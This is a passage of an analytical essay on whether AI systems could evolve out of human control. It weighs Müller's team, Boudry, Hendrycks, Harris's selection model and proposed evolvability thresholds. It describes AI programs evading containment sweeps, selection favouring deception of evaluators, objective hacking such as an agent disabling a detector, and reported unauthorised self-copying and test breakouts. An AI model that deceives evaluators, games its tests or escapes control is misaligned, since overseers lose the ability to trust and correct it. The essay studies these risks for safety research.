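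The team doesn't consider breeding safe either. Farmers select for traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over the cow. AI developers select for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. A coding agent can run commands and change files, so greater skill gives it more ways around a restriction.

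In the ecosystem scenario, evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Viruses have no intelligence, yet they have killed enormous numbers of people. Müller's team therefore thinks a more important milestone may be the point at which AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

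An ecosystem of AI systems might not lead to superintelligence. Tierra's programs mostly just became shorter, and uncontrolled evolution could likewise produce AI that is hard to remove but not especially clever.

### Inherited skills and borrowed code

Müller's team gives three reasons why AI could evolve faster than living things. One is that AI systems can inherit what their parents learned. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms or his knowledge of metal, but a copy of an agent can start with everything in the original's memory. Another is that an AI system can improve its descendants by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

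The third is that it can borrow existing code. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the team's AI equivalent, in which a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them.

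All three mechanisms are real, but having a way to borrow doesn't mean that much borrowing takes place, as EvoMap's mostly unused strategies show.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from borrowing. They argue that when improvements pass freely between lineages, the lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Large redesigns weaken it further, because classic Darwinian evolution works through small changes. This is a fair warning against treating all change in AI as natural selection. But bacteria have evolved resistance to many antibiotics even though their lines of descent are also tangled.

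### How containment can select for evasion

Müller's team expects that unless control of evolving AI is 100% effective, the systems that resist it will multiply, just as resistant bacteria multiply after an antibiotic kills the rest.

Suppose self-copying programs have spread across a network, and one in a million has a trait that helps it hide. Each security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 50% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. Every sweep makes the evasive programs 50 times as common relative to the ordinary ones. They make up 0.25% of the population after two sweeps, 11% after three and 86% after four.

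The requirement of 100% is too strict, though. In this example, half of the evasive programs survive each sweep, so they die out if each survivor leaves fewer than two copies before the next sweep. Smallpox disappeared similarly, after vaccination brought the average number of people each patient infected below one without protecting everybody. Imperfect containment can therefore work if it is strong enough against the most evasive variant and remains strong enough against any that evolve later.

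### Does the market already favor selfish AI?

Müller's team warns about a future loss of control. In the earlier paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between armed forces is already a form of natural selection, because organisations copy the designs that succeed and abandon the rest. He expects this to favor AI that deceives people, seeks power and protects itself.

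He illustrates his argument with two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. Lawless agents can therefore spread even if nobody wants them, and a few careful developers can't prevent this because their products lose market share.

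Hendrycks also expects millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would allow 42 minutes for each, and a billion would allow 2.5 seconds. A computer can edit a program in seconds, but the Darwin Gödel Machine needed about four hours to make and test each agent. Market selection is probably even slower, since customers need time to learn which product serves them best.

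Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, that is, when no intelligent being chooses what survives. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

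Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard today's AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, as animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

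The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of Hendrycks's argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. Under this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI counts as selfish, whatever its goals. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for a system whose unconditional goals include its own continued existence. The claim that markets favor selfishness is much easier to believe in the first sense than in the second.

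Boudry and Friederich also give examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy. They acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than either technology and that engineers understand it less well. Another difference is that passengers hear about crashes and can choose another airline. Markets reward safety less when faults stay hidden or the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

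### Boudry's commentary and the reply

Boudry's commentary on the paper, "Domesticated, not feral", appeared in PNAS, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a longer version. He objects first to the team's use of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce, and none of the agents copies itself in the wild. He is right that this is breeding, but it didn't prevent objective hacking in that project.

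Müller's team had argued that openly released models escape central control because users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and alter them. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, just as thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that the breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. If someone breeds AI to be addictive or to attack computers, Boudry argues, the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind evolution.

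This is less reassuring where many small choices produce a result that nobody chose. Examples include the drift towards permissive licences on Hugging Face and EvoMap's scoring rule, which rewards capsules that fix nothing, something presumably nobody at the company wanted. In such cases people control the copying but not what it favors. Boudry and Friederich themselves write that domestication comes in degrees, so it may be better to ask how much control people have than whether AI has gone feral.

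Boudry also compares feral AI to computer viruses. Attackers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades, and neither has won permanently. He expects the same with feral AI because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he thinks well-behaved AI could help hunt it down. In his view, only an AI that improved itself extremely fast could win before anyone responded. But as he and Friederich had pointed out earlier, the comparison has a weakness because most computer viruses copy themselves without mutation or recombination. People write the new versions, so the record of malware provides little evidence about programs that produce their own.

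Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on July 2 in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that as evolvable AI grows more complex, its breeders will be able to judge it only by its behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but a million tasks in real use would produce about ten disasters.

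In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behavior for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. But a dangerous puppy can hurt only the people near it, whereas developers may distribute a faulty model to millions of users before the fault appears.

The reply's second point concerns deception, which Müller and colleagues expect to give AI agents leverage over people, whether it evolves or comes from training. That leverage could help the agents gain further abilities, including replication with inherited variation. Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a deceptive person would, just as they can declare love in a romance. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, but he argues that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether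 it fools anyone. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively.

He may be right about motives, but selection can produce deception without them. During development, a model's future does depend on how its evaluators judge it, and retraining removes only the deception they notice. Boudry and Friederich had argued that a system needs selfish intentions before it will hide them, which would make the deception argument circular. But the tiny programs in Avida that evolved to evade Charles Ofria's speed test had no intentions.

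The reply also cites reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but they think it makes a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry's second essay raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that containment can fail, but evolution would also require the escaped agents to leave altered descendants, and nobody has reported that they did.

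The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry points out that caution can also do harm. He blames it for holding back nuclear power and so causing more deaths from air pollution.

The disagreement matters less than it might, because both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both regard uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI as dangerous, and Boudry even thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. The ban would also be a small sacrifice compared with giving up nuclear power, since it would leave nearly all uses of AI untouched. However, Müller's team goes further and wants the reproduction of AI under complete, centralised human control,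 which would be hard to combine with open models that anyone can download and copy.

### A model of AI that designs its successors

Much of this argument relies on comparisons with dogs, bacteria and viruses. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, tries to do without them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models a population of programs on these assumptions:

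- Each program designs its successors, with probabilities that depend only on the program itself.
- People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. This is the program's fitness.
- No design ever comes up twice, so the family tree branches but its branches never rejoin.
- Programs don't communicate, combine their code or react to what people do.

The amount of a program n in the next generation is

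yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of parent m in generation t, fₘ is that parent's fitness, and Qₙₘ is the chance that it designs n. The sum runs over all possible parents.

In the long run, a program's own fitness matters less than its descendants'. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1, while program B and all its descendants have 2. Starting from one unit of each, A's line grows to three units and stays there, while B's doubles every generation and reaches 32 after five. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents by their descendants' scores for much the same reason.

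Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs just one successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only more locked copies, so good designs are preserved as if in an archive. If fitness also has an upper limit, the whole population moves towards the highest fitness any reachable design can have.

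Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, and a program can reach it only with the maximum of both. Because the population approaches the highest possible fitness, it must approach the maximum for both capability and deception.

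A population with one deceptive program for every 1,000 honest ones shows how this happens. All the programs have a capability of 10 and keep their traits. Deception adds 3, so the deceptive line grows by a factor of 13 per generation and the honest line by 10. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs therefore rises by a factor of 1.3 each generation, and deceptive programs are in the majority after 27 generations, or four and a half days at four hours per generation. If deception added only 0.1, it would take about 700 generations. Harris's proof establishes the population's final makeup but not how long the population takes to reach it.

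The result is awkward for Boudry and Friederich because the model produces deception even though people control all the copying, as breeders do. Their best answer is that breeders punish deception. Suppose that a program loses 5 points when its deception is discovered and gains 3 when it isn't, while an honest program neither gains nor loses. Selection then removes the clumsy deceivers, but the highest reachable total is still 13. Punishment leads to honesty only if no reachable program can deceive its evaluators reliably enough to gain points overall.

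In the model, high fitness doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people either. If a single bad program can do unlimited harm, the expected result can be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness. This is the mathematical version of Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures.

### Would objective tests solve it?

Harris provisionally proposes taking human judgment out of deciding which programs reproduce. If a program's descendants get computing power only for its performance on a well-defined computational task, it gains nothing by impressing people. Harris acknowledges that objective hacking would remain, but he thinks selection would no longer specifically favor deceiving human evaluators.

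However, the same proof applies to objective hacking, because it doesn't require the second part of fitness to be deception. If fitness is the sum of real capability and points gained by exploiting the test, and programs inherit the two independently, the population will maximise both.

Several of the earlier cases fit this pattern. Ofria's test in Avida was automatic, and so was the detector that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled by removing its markers. Neither program had to influence anyone, but anyone who trusted their scores would have been misled. Removing people from the evaluation could even make such hacking harder to notice, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers found the missing markers by reading the agents' code.

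The remedy works best where hacking can't raise the score. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator accepted only exact methods, so a program could score well only by finding one. Tests for general intelligence are much less strict. People would have to replace their own judgement with something like a benchmark or another AI model, and selection would favour systems that exploit its flaws.

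Harris's model also leaves out much of what makes connected populations different, such as agents' ability to copy a useful trick from an unrelated line, whether it is a real skill or a way to cheat. His assumption that programs inherit capability and deception independently may be wrong too, because a more capable program might find it easier to deceive or have less need to.

### What evolvability thresholds would measure

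In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh of the Indian Council of Medical Research accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but doubt that regulators can enforce it as it stands. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both a model's abilities and the whole system around it. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" To show why this is urgent, they cite an agent that can rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

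The assessment would cover five properties. The table applies them to two systems from earlier sections.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | EvoMap |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes, inside the experiment | Agents copy strategies, not themselves |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, through its archive | Yes, as genes and capsules |
| Produces variation | Agents edit their own code | Agents write and adapt strategies |
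| Faces selection | Scores on two coding benchmarks | A score based mostly on agents' own claims |
| Can act on its surroundings | Runs commands and edits files | Depends on what each agent's owner allows |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has all five properties, although people choose its tests and hold its archive. A simple checklist would therefore flag as a risk a system that Boudry considers thoroughly domesticated. That warning might be justified, but regulators would also need to know how strong each property is and who could stop the process.

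Rana and Singh then propose conditions for release. An agent should not be able to obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant should run in an isolated environment and carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. An independent party should log its high-risk actions, and developers should test in advance whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are sensible, and most are easier to check than whether a system is "selfish". But they are mostly pass-or-fail requirements, and none gives a numerical threshold for evolvability.

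One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of surviving copies that each unauthorised copy leaves. An escaped population shrinks if this number is below one and grows if it is above one, which gives selection time to work. Calculating it would require a record of which copies came from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and merged models. Such records are hard to maintain even where the rules call for them, as they do on EvoMap, where the records are almost entirely missing.
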